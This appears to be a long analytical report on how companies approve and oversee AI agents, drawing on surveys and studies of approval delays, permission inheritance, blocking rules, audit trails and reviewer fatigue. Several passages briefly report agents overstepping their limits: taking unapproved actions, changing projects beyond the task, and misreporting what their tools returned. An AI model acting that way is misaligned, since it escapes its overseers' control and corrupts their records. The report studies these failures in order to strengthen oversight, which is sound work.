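The loss grows when each experiment depends on the one before. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) studied 51 successful uses of AI in companies and found that every project with an identifiable development method had proceeded by trial and revision. A team that works this way can't request its next experiment until it has seen the last result. If each approval takes a month, the team can finish about eight two-week experiments a year, compared with 26 without the wait.

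A request probably waits in a queue for much of the month. If a committee meets once a month, a request waits two weeks on average before anyone discusses it, and a single question from the committee can add another month. Weekly meetings would cut the average wait to three or four days without making the review less thorough.

Some delays are justified, though. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) covers a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software. Respondents named agentic workflows as the AI projects that reviews and risk requirements most often slowed, paused or complicated. Nearly half also reported at least one incident in the past year in which AI had taken an unapproved action. A reviewer who knew about those incidents would have good reason to take longer over agents.

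Delay also does little harm if the work would have achieved little. One organisation in the AWS study appeared to be 88 per cent "adopted", but AI produced better work there in fewer than one in 5,000 sessions. AWS had no commercial reason to publicise this figure.

### Why teams stop asking

*Reimagine 2026* describes slow policy on AI use as "pushing it underground". One leader said that chief information officers who had spent years managing shadow IT, meaning technology that staff use without approval, now face shadow AI at ten times the scale. This is one person's impression, but AI plausibly makes the problem worse, because a subscription costs little and works the same afternoon. Teams that skip approval avoid a month's wait and face consequences only if somebody finds out.

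A thorough review can therefore be less safe than a quick one if teams avoid it. Suppose a slow review catches 90 per cent of the serious problems in the projects it examines, while a quick review that every team uses catches 70 per cent. If more than about 22 per cent of teams avoid the slow review, it catches fewer problems overall than the quick one, assuming their projects are as risky as the rest. If teams avoid it because they expect a refusal, their projects are probably riskier, and the slow review does worse at an even lower rate of avoidance.

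Bans may not help much either. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company as saying, "Blocking access doesn't work." The manager uploads company information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications.

Slow approval is only one cause of unapproved use. An MIT study reported by Fortune (2025) found that 40 per cent of companies had bought official subscriptions to language models, while employees at more than 90 per cent regularly used personal tools. So in at least half of the companies, staff were using AI without a subscription from their employer. Those companies may have needed only to offer a tool.

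Some people also want to keep their use of AI secret. Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 1,500 IT professionals by the software company Ivanti, 42 per cent of organisational leaders hid their use of AI, compared with 23 per cent of other employees. About half of the leaders who hid it wanted a "secret advantage". Faster approval wouldn't persuade these leaders to ask for it, and they are badly placed to enforce rules they avoid themselves.

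IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports that 21.1 per cent of organisations couldn't account for unsanctioned agents. The figure comes from a survey of 750 leaders by AvePoint, another seller of governance software.

### What the remedies cost

The executives' first remedy is to sort projects by risk before they start, as Bradesco does with its classification tree. Suppose a committee can review 10 projects a month but receives 12. After a year, 24 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait more than two months. If a questionnaire clears half of the new requests immediately, the committee receives six a month and can work through the backlog in half a year.

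In exchange, nobody looks closely at the projects that the questionnaire clears, and teams soon learn which answers get a project through. A team could truthfully say that its experiment uses no personal data, then connect it to the customer database a month later. To catch this, the company would have to recheck some cleared projects, which would take up part of the time saved.

AWS also advises companies to set security limits outside the agent, because agents "can misinterpret or work around embedded rules". The kettle shop's agent might misread an instruction not to refund more than $200, but a cap in the payment system would apply anyway. The agent could still refund a $300 order in two payments of $150, so the shop would also need a cap on the total refunded for each order. Each limit takes time to build and will sometimes block a refund that the customer deserves.

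Companies have to set up these limits before they see any benefit. Cox Automotive paused its wider AI rollout to build identity controls, connections and guardrails, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*. A company that does this waits once for many projects instead of waiting for each one. This is worthwhile if dozens of projects will use the same controls, but not if the company plans only two or three.

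Delta Air Lines took its first agent from plan to production in two months. It built a switch that can block traffic to an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold. The switch works only if the scores reflect the problem. Delta's agents still work under human supervision, so for now the switch is an additional safeguard. Both companies described their experience at AWS's conference, where speakers were unlikely to dwell on failures.

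The third remedy concerns approval of an agent's individual actions, whereas the month-long wait was for permission to start a project. AWS recommends that people approve a new agent's actions and give it more autonomy only after it has proved reliable, while keeping the option to tighten control again. AWS advises leaders to "treat it like probation for a new hire."

AWS is building a similar idea into its products. At its Japanese conference in June 2026, senior vice-president Dave Brown said trust had to be earned. He described security AI that starts in a learning mode and later moves to automatic enforcement (Mynavi News, *AWS白幡社長「AIエージェントを使いこなせるのは『フライホイール』を持つ企業」*, 2026).

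A useful probation can take a long time. For the shop to be 95 per cent confident that its agent gets fewer than 1 per cent of refunds wrong, a clerk must check about 300 in a row without finding an error. This takes 15 working days at 20 refunds a day. But if only three refunds a month exceed $1,000, the same test for large refunds would take more than eight years. Probation can therefore show whether an agent is ready to handle common cases alone, but it provides little evidence about rare ones, where a mistake may cost the most.

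If the supplier updates the model every two months and the shop repeats the test each time, the agent will spend more than a third of its working days on probation. The shop also learns little from the record if the clerk approves refunds without reading them.

Leaders may also relax control because they are used to a system, regardless of how well it has performed. In Ivanti's survey, 68 per cent of IT professionals had seen AI produce false output that could have affected operations, and 16 per cent said such errors had reached live systems. People with more experience of AI had seen more of these failures but trusted AI more. Of the most advanced users, 49 per cent completely trusted AI output that influenced IT decisions. They may have learned which outputs are safe to trust, but a company that relied on their confidence could end a system's probation too early.

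### Wanting faster approval and better control

Many leaders want AI projects to be approved faster and overseen more effectively. In November 2026, Avanade, a consulting and technology company, published a survey it had commissioned of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Eighty-seven per cent said AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive. Of those, 91 per cent (about 79 per cent of all respondents) also said their company needed a more effective way of approving, monitoring and controlling AI.

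A company can have both faster approval and more thorough review if requests spend most of the wait in a queue. If a request waits a month for three hours of attention, the company can shorten the wait to a week and still spend six hours on it. It would need more reviewers or fewer requests, which is why sorting requests by risk is attractive. The two goals conflict only when the checks themselves take the time, as they would if an agent had to be tested on several hundred refunds.

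Companies that hurry may also have problems. Among those that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46 per cent reported security, privacy, regulatory or compliance problems, and 25 per cent reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Help Net Security gives no matching figures for slower companies, so it isn't clear how much speed contributed to these problems.

### How the wording changes the answer

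More than half of Avanade's respondents said the AI their teams use can act within defined rules without routine review, or can complete whole processes without human approval. In another survey, 77 per cent of respondents hesitated to let AI make decisions without approval. The questions were quite different, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

Avanade's headline figure combines a mild answer with a strong one, and for generative AI the total was 54 per cent. The Tribune's *Indian companies trust AI with greater autonomy* reports that 19 per cent of all respondents said generative AI completed defined processes from start to finish without routine approval. If both figures come from the same question, about 35 per cent chose the milder answer. Another 29 per cent said their organisation required explicit approval before generative AI acted.

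A leader can give the milder answer and still be quite cautious. If the kettle shop's agent pays refunds under $50 by itself and passes the rest to a clerk, it acts within defined rules without routine review. The shop's owner could report this to Avanade and also truthfully tell another interviewer that she wouldn't let the agent decide a $900 refund alone. Avanade's question also covered older technology such as robotic process automation, which companies have often let run unattended.

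In Ivanti's survey, the same respondents drew this distinction. Between 46 and 52 per cent reported that AI acted autonomously on each of four tasks, such as restarting services and applying patches. But 55 per cent said they would never rely on AI without human review for high-severity incidents. Asking only about patches or only about severe incidents would have given a one-sided picture of how willing IT departments are to let AI act alone.

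In HFS Research's *Market Impact Report* (2026), only 7 per cent of 505 executives at very large companies said AI operated with high autonomy in "critical workflows". Another 20 per cent reported partial autonomy in selected processes. The word "critical" may make the first figure much lower, because a process that runs without approval every day wouldn't count towards it if the executive didn't consider it critical.

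Leaders answer most enthusiastically when the question is conditional. In Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026), almost all of 200 senior leaders said there were specific conditions under which they would let agents change live systems autonomously. This commits them to very little, because a leader can say yes while thinking of a condition that no current agent meets. Caylent, an AWS partner that sells help with such systems, took the answer in its press release as a sign that willingness isn't the barrier.

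Answers also depend on whether a question is about rules or practice. In Ivanti's survey, 85 per cent said every agent and AI workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42 per cent said accountability held up in practice. Company pride may inflate some answers. Almost 80 per cent of Avanade's 230 Brazilian respondents thought their company presented itself as more mature in AI than it was, according to Veja's *Sua empresa é tão avançada em IA quanto diz?*.

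A more useful survey would include questions about specific actions and their value, such as whether anyone approved the last $500 refund before it was paid.

### Approving every output or reviewing exceptions

Pereira and colleagues at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab compared how much companies gained under different kinds of oversight. They studied 51 cases from 41 organisations in seven countries, interviewing executives and project leaders between August 2025 and February 2026. They sorted the cases into three groups. In "escalation" cases, AI handled at least 80 per cent of the work alone, and people reviewed exceptions or a sample. In "approval" cases, a person reviewed every output before anyone acted on it. In "collaboration" cases, people and AI worked on each task together.

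The median productivity gain was 71 per cent with escalation and 30 per cent with approval. Some difference would follow from simple arithmetic. Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand and AI does it in almost no time, but checking the result takes six minutes. Checking every result saves 40 per cent of staff time, while checking one in five saves 88 per cent.

However, the companies used the two arrangements for different work. Pereira and colleagues point out that escalation was typical of high-volume tasks with recoverable mistakes, while approval and collaboration were used for regulated or high-stakes work. Their averages by function show how much the task matters.

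| Function | Typical oversight | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| IT operations | Escalation | 90% |
| Field service | Approval | 80% |
| Customer support | Escalation | 71% |
| Clinical documentation | Approval | 66% |
| Coding | Collaboration | 54% |
| Claims processing | Escalation | 50% |

Field service gained more with approval than claims processing did with escalation, so a company that switches from approval to escalation shouldn't expect its gain to rise from 30 to 71 per cent. In clinical documentation, a company may be unable to switch, because the law requires doctors to review every note.

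Human checking can also be quick. A financial services company in the study cut the time to produce a marketing campaign from seven weeks to six hours, even though people still refined the content and checked its quality. They did this during production, so a finished campaign didn't have to wait for a separate committee.

Productivity figures can also omit the consequences of mistakes. A logistics company in the study used AI to process more than 100,000 invoices a year with 85 per cent accuracy, and cut the staff doing it from seven to two. If accuracy means the share of invoices without an error, at least 15,000 a year need correcting, or about 30 per working day for each remaining employee. They can keep up only if they know which invoices are wrong. The president accepted 80 per cent accuracy because he wanted to cut costs and clear the backlog at once, but the same error rate would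 be unacceptable for payments that the company couldn't recover.

The researchers chose only projects that had moved beyond the pilot stage and delivered measurable value, and they relied mainly on what participants reported. Companies where escalation led to an expensive failure are therefore likely to be missing, which could make escalation look safer than it is. The same selection weakens the finding that security requirements didn't stop any of the projects, since a stopped project couldn't have entered the study. A company could get better evidence from its own work by randomly assigning similar refunds to the two arrangements, then comparing staff time and the errors that reached customers.

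## Managers and governance heads: the tasks and controls they specify

Pereira and colleagues compared companies that had already chosen a kind of oversight. In three other studies, business-process specialists, team leaders and AI governance executives described what they would want from agents. The process specialists and team leaders mostly described agents they expected to have, but the governance study included interviews at companies that already run many agents.

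### Which tasks process specialists would hand over

The 22 practitioners in Vu and colleagues' study work on business processes, the steps a company follows to do things like fill an order or pay a supplier. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, they answered questions about agents' autonomy and adaptability, how agents should work with people, and what rules agents would need.

The practitioners wanted agents for routine work such as data entry, document processing and user administration. They also saw uses for them in finding the causes of faults, predicting demand and monitoring transactions for fraud. One said processes often get stuck on errors in master data (shared records of things like products and prices) and thought an agent could "analyze and fix these autonomously".

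They recommended that companies be able to set an agent's autonomy separately for each task. An agent would have more freedom in low-risk work, such as preparing data, and less when changing systems or communicating with outsiders.

One setting for the whole agent would work badly because a single job often includes both steps the agent can safely take alone and steps that need approval. Suppose an order for 400 pumps is stuck because the warehouse doesn't recognise the product code. An agent can safely search for the mismatch and draft a correction. But changing the shared product record affects every other order for that pump, and an e-mail to the customer may commit the company to a new delivery date. With one setting, the company would have to either let the agent rewrite records and make promises without approval or have somebody approve every search.

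One practitioner opposed letting agents change source systems (the systems that hold the original records) or install applications because different teams manage those systems and have to coordinate changes. Even a correct change can cause trouble, for example if an agent updates the pump's code while the warehouse is halfway through relabelling its shelves. An agreement with the warehouse team might remove this objection in a way that better test results wouldn't.

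Some of the practitioners' wishes conflict. Master data usually sits in source systems, so an agent that fixed product codes on its own would change systems that other teams want to protect. The practitioners also suggested agents for customer service but wanted limits on external communication. A company could deal with both conflicts by dividing the tasks further. The agent might correct the code on one order but only propose a change to the shared record, and it might tell customers where an order is but leave new delivery dates to a person.

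Each division adds a setting that somebody has to choose and maintain. A company with 40 processes of 25 steps each would have 1,000 settings, so most companies would probably group similar steps. None of the practitioners had used an agent, so their interviews can't show how well this works. Most of the practitioners also came from selected multinationals, which can maintain more elaborate rules than a small firm can.

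The practitioners wanted records to vary with the task too. A note of the outcome would be enough for a routine decision, but for a complex one they wanted to see how the agent had decided. Managers would get summaries, while technical staff would get logs detailed enough to reverse a change. If an agent failed, the organisation using it would be ultimately responsible, but the first people to contact would be the application's owner or its main users.

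*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI, found that people in general have a similar preference for setting an agent's autonomy separately for each step of a task, so the preference may not be peculiar to people whose job is to divide work into steps. Each respondent judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life and work. The amount of automation people wanted varied substantially between areas, and many wanted an agent to do most of a task while a person kept the final say. Those who trusted the agent more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who worried about losing personal fulfilment wanted less. Unlike the respondents, who were choosing for themselves, a manager who delegates work to an agent is often choosing for other people.

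### Agents that would lead people

Managers may feel differently when the agent would take over part of their own job. In *Beyond stuck in the middle* (Electronic Markets, 2026), Jünke and Möller studied "automated leadership agents", which perform tasks that human leaders usually handle. They interviewed 24 leaders for a total of 31 hours and held three focus groups with employees, which lasted four and a half hours in all.

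Participants expected these agents to play four roles in the same organisation: "algorithmic authority", "collaborative co-leader", "automated leader-assistant" and "obedient operator". Judging by the names, if the task were to schedule weekly shifts at a warehouse, an authority would assign the shifts itself, a co-leader would work them out with the supervisor, an assistant would draft a plan for her, and an operator would enter the plan she had already made.

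These roles could easily get confused. If the supervisor thinks the agent's plan is a draft that staff will question, but the staff think it is her decision, nobody checks it. Setting the agent's level of autonomy for each task is therefore not enough unless everyone affected knows what that level is.

Because participants placed the agents in middle management, the agents may also receive conflicting instructions. A regional director might tell the shift agent to cut overtime by 10 per cent in the same week that the supervisor tells it to fully staff the Christmas rush. A human manager would probably ring one of them, but an agent needs a rule about whose instruction comes first or when to escalate. Jünke and Möller warn of a high risk of role conflict and ambiguity.

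Four preregistered studies by Raveendhran, Jago and colleagues (2027) found that leaders were reluctant to let AI assistants handle interactions with employees. The consistent reason was that people expect leaders to show care. Leaders' desire to keep control of the interaction mattered more in some contexts than in others.

Stronger controls over the agent may therefore do little to change a leader's mind. If a supervisor reads and approves an agent's message to an employee whose father has died, she fully controls what it says, but the employee may still be hurt to learn that she didn't write it. HT Media had a similar reason for leaving editorial work to its journalists. A supervisor who felt this way might let an agent plan shifts but talk to an employee herself about why their work has got worse.

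Other tasks combine calculation with conversation. In *Hello! I'm Your Automated Leader*, Jünke, Wessels and Möller (2026) built an agent for target agreement, in which a manager and an employee agree on what the employee should achieve. They asked people to think aloud while using it, then drew up design principles for the agent's interaction, social identity and appearance. An employer would also need to decide what happens when an employee rejects a target.

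*Leading by Algorithm* (Juenke, Khosrawi-Rad and colleagues, 2025) lists 13 requirements for a leadership agent, ranging from fairness and data security to avatars and playfulness. One is "autonomous operation with human veto". Like the paper discussed above, it reports on 24 leaders, in this case all German. It also reports on three employee focus groups, with a fourth to validate the results. The two papers share a first author and probably use the same interviews, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

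If nobody responds, a veto rule lets the agent's plan take effect, while an approval rule blocks it. Under an approval rule, the staff would have no plan if the warehouse supervisor were ill on Friday. A veto makes sense for shifts, where having no plan is usually worse than having a mediocre one, but it would make much less sense for dismissals. It also requires a delay before the agent acts, so that the supervisor has time to see the plan and stop it before the shift starts.

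Who holds the veto also matters. If only the supervisor can overrule the plan, an employee with a hospital appointment has to persuade her first. Letting employees reject their own shifts gives them more protection, but the agent may then be unable to fill the unpopular ones.

Employees and leaders could reasonably want different things here, because the agent would direct the employees. Combining both groups' wishes in a single list of 13 can hide these differences. The employees also had much less time to speak, and they spoke in groups.

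One requirement, "no visible control function", probably matters more to employees and presumably means that staff shouldn't feel watched. But the list also includes transparency, so an employer couldn't merely hide the monitoring and would have to limit what the agent monitors.

### What 370 governance executives rated as critical

Elsayed and Jones (2026), in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance decisions. They also interviewed ten governance practitioners and other experts at large companies that were expanding their use of agents. The interviewees were more interested in which agents were connected and what each was allowed to do than in how the underlying model worked.

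Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, and they thank the company's experts for their insights. They don't report the wording of the survey questions or how they found the respondents. Credo AI's *The State of AI Governance* (2026) covers 371 senior leaders and may use the same survey. It reports that only 4 per cent of enterprises have governance mature enough to keep up, a finding that could help the company sell its software.

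The executives rated several things that would help them trust an agent's decisions.

| Control | Share of executives | Ratings included |
|---|---|---|
| Software that blocks an agent if it violates a policy | 80.2% | Critical or highly critical |
| An audit trail of the agent's logic and sources | 76.1% | Critical or highly critical |
| Human oversight of high-impact decisions | 40% | Highly critical only |

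The 40 per cent for human oversight leaves out executives who rated it "critical", while the other two figures include "critical" ratings, so they don't show that twice as many executives want blocking as want oversight. The comparable figure for oversight would be 85 per cent, the highest of the three, if another 45 per cent rated it "critical", but 60 per cent, the lowest, if only another 20 per cent did.

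Elsayed and Jones say that blocking and audit trails had the "broadest demand", which suggests that the combined figure for oversight was lower than 76.1 per cent. Oversight could still have received the most "highly critical" ratings. Without the full results, nobody can say which of the three the executives considered most important.

They also didn't have to choose between the controls. If all 370 respondents rated both blocking and audit trails, at least 56 per cent considered both critical or highly critical.

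### How an agent can pass on its maker's access

The interviewees were particularly worried about permission inheritance. Agents in large companies usually run with the access rights of the person who created them, and anyone who can use the agent may benefit from those rights. A governance professional in healthcare explained that a colleague without access to health data could get that data through an agent made by someone with access.

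Suppose a ward manager builds an agent that reports which beds will be free. She can open patients' records, so the agent can too. She shares it with a colleague who schedules cleaning and isn't allowed to see those records. He asks why bed 12 will be empty on Friday, and the agent replies that the patient is moving to the cancer unit. Nobody has hacked anything, and the records system still correctly denies him access.

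He then connects the bed agent to a second agent that books cleaners, which sends its notes to a contractor's agent. The patient's diagnosis may now leave the hospital, even though the ward manager has never heard of the other two agents.

Interviewees wanted several kinds of record that would help in a case like this. Almost all agreed that a company should start with an inventory of its agents.

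| Record | What it contains | What the hospital would learn | What it wouldn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent inventory | Each agent's owner, location and status | The bed agent exists and belongs to the ward manager | What data the agent can open |
| Agent card | The agent's abilities, connections, risks, autonomy level and evidence that its access is no wider than necessary | The agent can open whole patient records but needs only bed numbers | Connections that staff add after the last update |
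| Dependency graph | A map of direct and indirect connections between agents and tools | Data can reach the contractor through the booking agent | Whether a diagnosis has already reached the contractor |
| Decision trace | The agent's reasoning steps and use of tools, ideally with the permissions it had at the time | When the agent disclosed the diagnosis | Disclosures that haven't happened yet |

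Elsayed and Jones propose generating the cards automatically from the platforms that agents run on, so that the cards stay up to date. This would help with agents on platforms the hospital knows about, but not with an agent that a doctor runs through a personal account.

The dependency graph would also help the hospital decide which agent to stop, a problem one interviewee raised by asking, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Switching off the booking agent would cut the link to the contractor, but the cleaning scheduler could still request patient information. Switching off the bed agent would stop both leaks but might disrupt other agents that rely on it.

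### From a person who approves to a system that blocks

Automatic blocking appeals to governance executives partly because of the number of agents. Elsayed and Jones say that some companies have created thousands of them, often with tools that let employees build agents without programming. People can't check every action at that scale, but software can compare each action with a policy before it takes effect.

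A blocking rule still relies on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier. A reviewer decides about a particular message to a particular contractor, while the person who writes the rule decides in advance about thousands of messages she will never see. The rule applies consistently and isn't subject to fatigue, but a mistake in it also affects every message.

The main objection is that a block covers only what somebody foresaw. Suppose the hospital blocks any message to a contractor that contains a diagnosis. The agent then tells the contractor that the patient in bed 12 needs a room near the chemotherapy suite. The software lets the message through because it contains no diagnosis, but the contractor can guess the diagnosis from it. A careful human reviewer might have noticed the problem.

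Suppose the hospital's rules stop 90 of every 100 harmful actions its agents attempt, while a reviewer working alone would catch 70. If she is equally good at spotting the kinds of harm the rules miss, she would catch seven of the remaining ten, so using both would stop 97. The hospital can't have her check everything, so it makes sense to reserve her for actions that could do the most damage. One interviewee took this view about agents that change machinery settings, insisting that "there has to be a human validation".

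The objection is weaker against limits on access than against rules about content. If the bed agent can open only a list of bed numbers and dates, it can't reveal a patient's illness, however someone words the question, so nobody has to foresee each way the information could leak. But the hospital has to know what the agent needs, and tight limits make an agent less useful. The bed agent, for example, couldn't warn the cleaners that a room needs disinfecting after an infectious patient leaves.

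Credo AI argues that a choice between allowing and denying an action "either blocks too much or catches too little". Its product can also escalate an action or give advice. The company sells these extra options, but its argument is sound. The hospital could let the agent send bed numbers, block diagnoses and escalate any other mention of a patient. It would still have to decide in advance which messages belong in which group, but escalating any message its rules don't cover would be safer than allowing it.

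Audit trails help with cases that other controls miss, though they don't stop anything by themselves. The hospital can use one to find out that its agent mentioned the chemotherapy suite, and then write a better rule. Staff may also be able to reverse a change, as the process specialists wanted, but they can't undo the disclosure of information a contractor has already read. The record of which tools an agent used is probably more reliable than the agent's own account of its reasoning, since Mitchell and colleagues found evidence of agents misreporting what their tools had returned.

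Many organisations don't yet have the controls that these executives consider critical. Deloitte reports that about 80 per cent of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, such as clear rules on which decisions need approval, real-time monitoring and audit trails. The market research firm IDC (2026) found that 60 per cent of security leaders lacked basic controls for containing agents, and that 35 per cent couldn't shut down a rogue agent.

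## The staff who answer an agent's approval requests

When a leader says that a human approves an agent's actions, that human is usually someone else, such as a clerk, nurse or programmer who answers the agent's requests while trying to finish other work.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who answer agents' approval requests, and then surveyed 115. A coding agent may ask its user for permission to change a file, run a command or connect to an outside service. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the detailed questions about these requests.

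### What practitioners understand

Almost half of the interviewees said they understood the agent's behaviour only partly or not at all. In the survey, 73 per cent said they understood it fully. The two groups may differ in how well they understand the agent, but people also tend to overrate their own understanding, and researchers using a questionnaire can't ask them to explain.

The interviewees were most confident about what they could see, such as the files an agent had changed. They were less sure how the agent chose its steps, when it decided to ask for permission or how it used their data. This is a problem for approval because the person has to decide before there is a result. One practitioner approved an action expecting one thing, and the agent did another. In the survey, 62.6 per cent doubted whether agents were doing what they claimed.

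Many practitioners make up for this by checking afterwards. Almost three-quarters review the agent's changes by hand, and two-thirds look at its logs or reasoning. Checking afterwards suits code, because a programmer can usually restore an earlier version, but it wouldn't help a clerk whose agent had already e-mailed the wrong customer.

A user can understand an approval request, grant it and still get a result she didn't want. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. Its permission also allowed it to change other projects, and it did, even though the task didn't involve them. Salerno and colleagues want permission tools to distinguish what an agent may do from what the user asked it to do.

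### How they decide

Practitioners judged requests largely by how much harm an action could do and whether they could undo it, much as the Indian executives did.

| Type of request | Response, compared with other requests | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Work in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
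| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| An action that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Full administrator access | Would never grant | 56.1% |

These rules are sensible, but a person has to read a request to apply them. Only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully. About a third skim them, and 20.6 per cent approve by default.

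In answer to another question, 70.1 per cent said they paid close attention to permissions. So at least 24 people said they paid close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. Some of them may look only at the file name, which 31.8 per cent of respondents said they check. Others may overestimate how careful they are.

Approving requests without reading them can be reasonable. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where software limits what the agent can reach. If the worst outcome is a broken test file, reading every request would waste time. The same habit is dangerous on a system that customers depend on, yet only 30.8 per cent of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

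### Approval in eleven teams at one company

These practitioners came from many companies, so their answers can't show whether colleagues have the same rules. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports on eleven teams at one software company, where a colleague interviewed staff between July and September 2026.

In one team, 32 of 33 people said their agent could execute actions, meaning it could edit files, run commands or open changes for review. The question didn't cover whether they used these abilities or whether somebody had to approve each action. An agent that can only open changes for review may be unable to make them take effect on its own, so the 32 answers could describe very different levels of autonomy.

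A different questionnaire asked ten people about human control of the agent. One said it acted unsupervised, three said it needed approval, two said it didn't execute actions and four were unsure. Ten people are too few to represent the company, but if its leaders believed that a human approved every action, they could hardly rely on the four who were unsure.

Staff also described automated workflows, but did not always say which actions the AI took or where a person had to approve them. The workflows may have had approval steps that the notes left out. Most interviews lasted 10 to 30 minutes. The interviewer made no recordings and sometimes condensed answers while typing them.

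Staff also knew little about the company's rules on AI tools and data handling. Of 65 people asked, 41 knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. Frequent users did only slightly better, with 31 of 36 unaware or unclear. Verì stresses that these answers don't show whether a policy existed or whether anyone broke it. The form had no option for people who knew the policy and ignored it. Still, an approval rule can't guide people who have never heard of it, so it would work only if the software enforced it.

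### Why approval weakens

The number of requests is an obvious cause. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something "every 10 seconds". Reading every request properly could use up much of the time the agent saves.

Network operations staff already leave many alerts uninvestigated. ITmedia's *ネットワーク運用、AIにどこまで任せる？* describes a survey of 1,000 IT decision-makers that the research firm Omdia carried out for the network company Cisco, which promotes agents for handling alerts. Their organisations receive an average of about 4,100 monitoring alerts and events a day, more than half of them about the network. Investigating all the network alerts by hand would take about 100 specialists, and about 46 per cent are closed without investigation. Alerts are not approval requests, but approval requests would compete for the same people's time.

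Deadlines make staff review an agent's work less carefully. One practitioner with three hours to deliver some code said, "I'm not going to read anything", and planned to test the code afterwards. Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish.

Refusing a request can also make more work for the reviewer, who has to find another way to do the task and perhaps explain the delay. The damage from approving a bad request, however, may not appear for weeks, or people may not connect it with her. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny, and advise against letting someone who benefits from an output approve it. Users of coding agents are in that position, since they want the agent to finish their own work.

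More information doesn't necessarily help reviewers. To judge a step properly, they may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier actions and what its tools returned, but much of this passes too quickly to follow. In the practitioners' survey, 42.1 per cent of respondents sometimes cut short or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own, and approval requests normally show them the agent's decision first.

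About a third of respondents had also become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee was concerned at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. Others relaxed after an agent had done well several times, which is more reasonable, though a log of approvals would look the same in both cases.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has reported that users approve 93 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Salerno and colleagues. This doesn't prove that the users are careless, because what matters is whether they refuse the bad requests. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and only 20 are bad, a reviewer who judged every one correctly would approve 98 per cent.

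Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants explicitly approved most of these excessive actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer of them than either approval of each action or review by an AI model. When participants could set standing rules, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them, which returned the decision to the moment when they were least likely to think about it.

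In open-source projects, maintainers merged changes written partly by AI faster, and with fewer recorded comments and reviews, than changes written by people alone. The AI-assisted changes may have been simpler, so this doesn't show that the maintainers were less careful.

Leaders could easily mistake cursory approvals for evidence that an agent performs well. Suppose a manager sees that staff refused only three of 5,000 requests last quarter and decides that the agent no longer needs approval. The low refusal rate is good evidence for her decision if staff read the requests, but if they were tired and clicked through them, she has given the agent more autonomy because of their fatigue. The same problem can arise with software that learns from past approvals, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

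### Who takes the blame

Even a careless approval leaves a record of who gave it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator protects the system and the organisations behind it by taking the blame.

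Suppose a hospital agent drafts medication summaries and a nurse has an hour to approve 80 of them, or 45 seconds each. One summary leaves out a dose, she approves it, and a patient is harmed. The log records her name and the time of the approval, but not who decided that an hour was enough.

Healthcare is a useful comparison because the person who approves often has professional training and legal responsibility. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025. Nearly all said current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One described the systems as "0% autonomous". Only two interviewees were listed as clinical end users, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, and many of the others were researchers, so the interviews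 are probably better evidence that people think oversight is necessary than of how carefully busy clinicians carry it out.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues write that American malpractice law holds doctors responsible whether they follow a harmful AI recommendation or ignore a helpful one. One interviewee thought a surgeon might distrust a tool because surgeons are "on the hook" for the result. Unlike programmers approving a test file, doctors have this liability as a reason to check carefully.

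A doctor who can reject a recommendation has some control, so she isn't fully in a moral crumple zone. But her control depends on what she can see. Another interviewee pointed out that AI output can be dangerous because of what it omits, such as the dose of a medicine in milligrams. A reviewer can check a wrong dose against the patient's record, but she may not notice a missing one unless she knows to look for it.

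Some reviewers deserve blame, for example if they had ten minutes and the right records but didn't look. But if even a careful person couldn't have found the error in the time available, punishing the reviewer won't prevent the next error, and it gives managers and suppliers an excuse to leave the system as it is.

Companies could reduce this risk by deciding who is responsible before anything goes wrong. It is unclear how many have done so. Help Net Security reported the 85 per cent figure from Ivanti's survey as the share with a named owner for every agent, but Ivanti (2026) describes it as the share with AI policies or oversight mechanisms. A company can have such a policy and still record only the reviewer's name in the log.

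### Leaders are more confident than specialists

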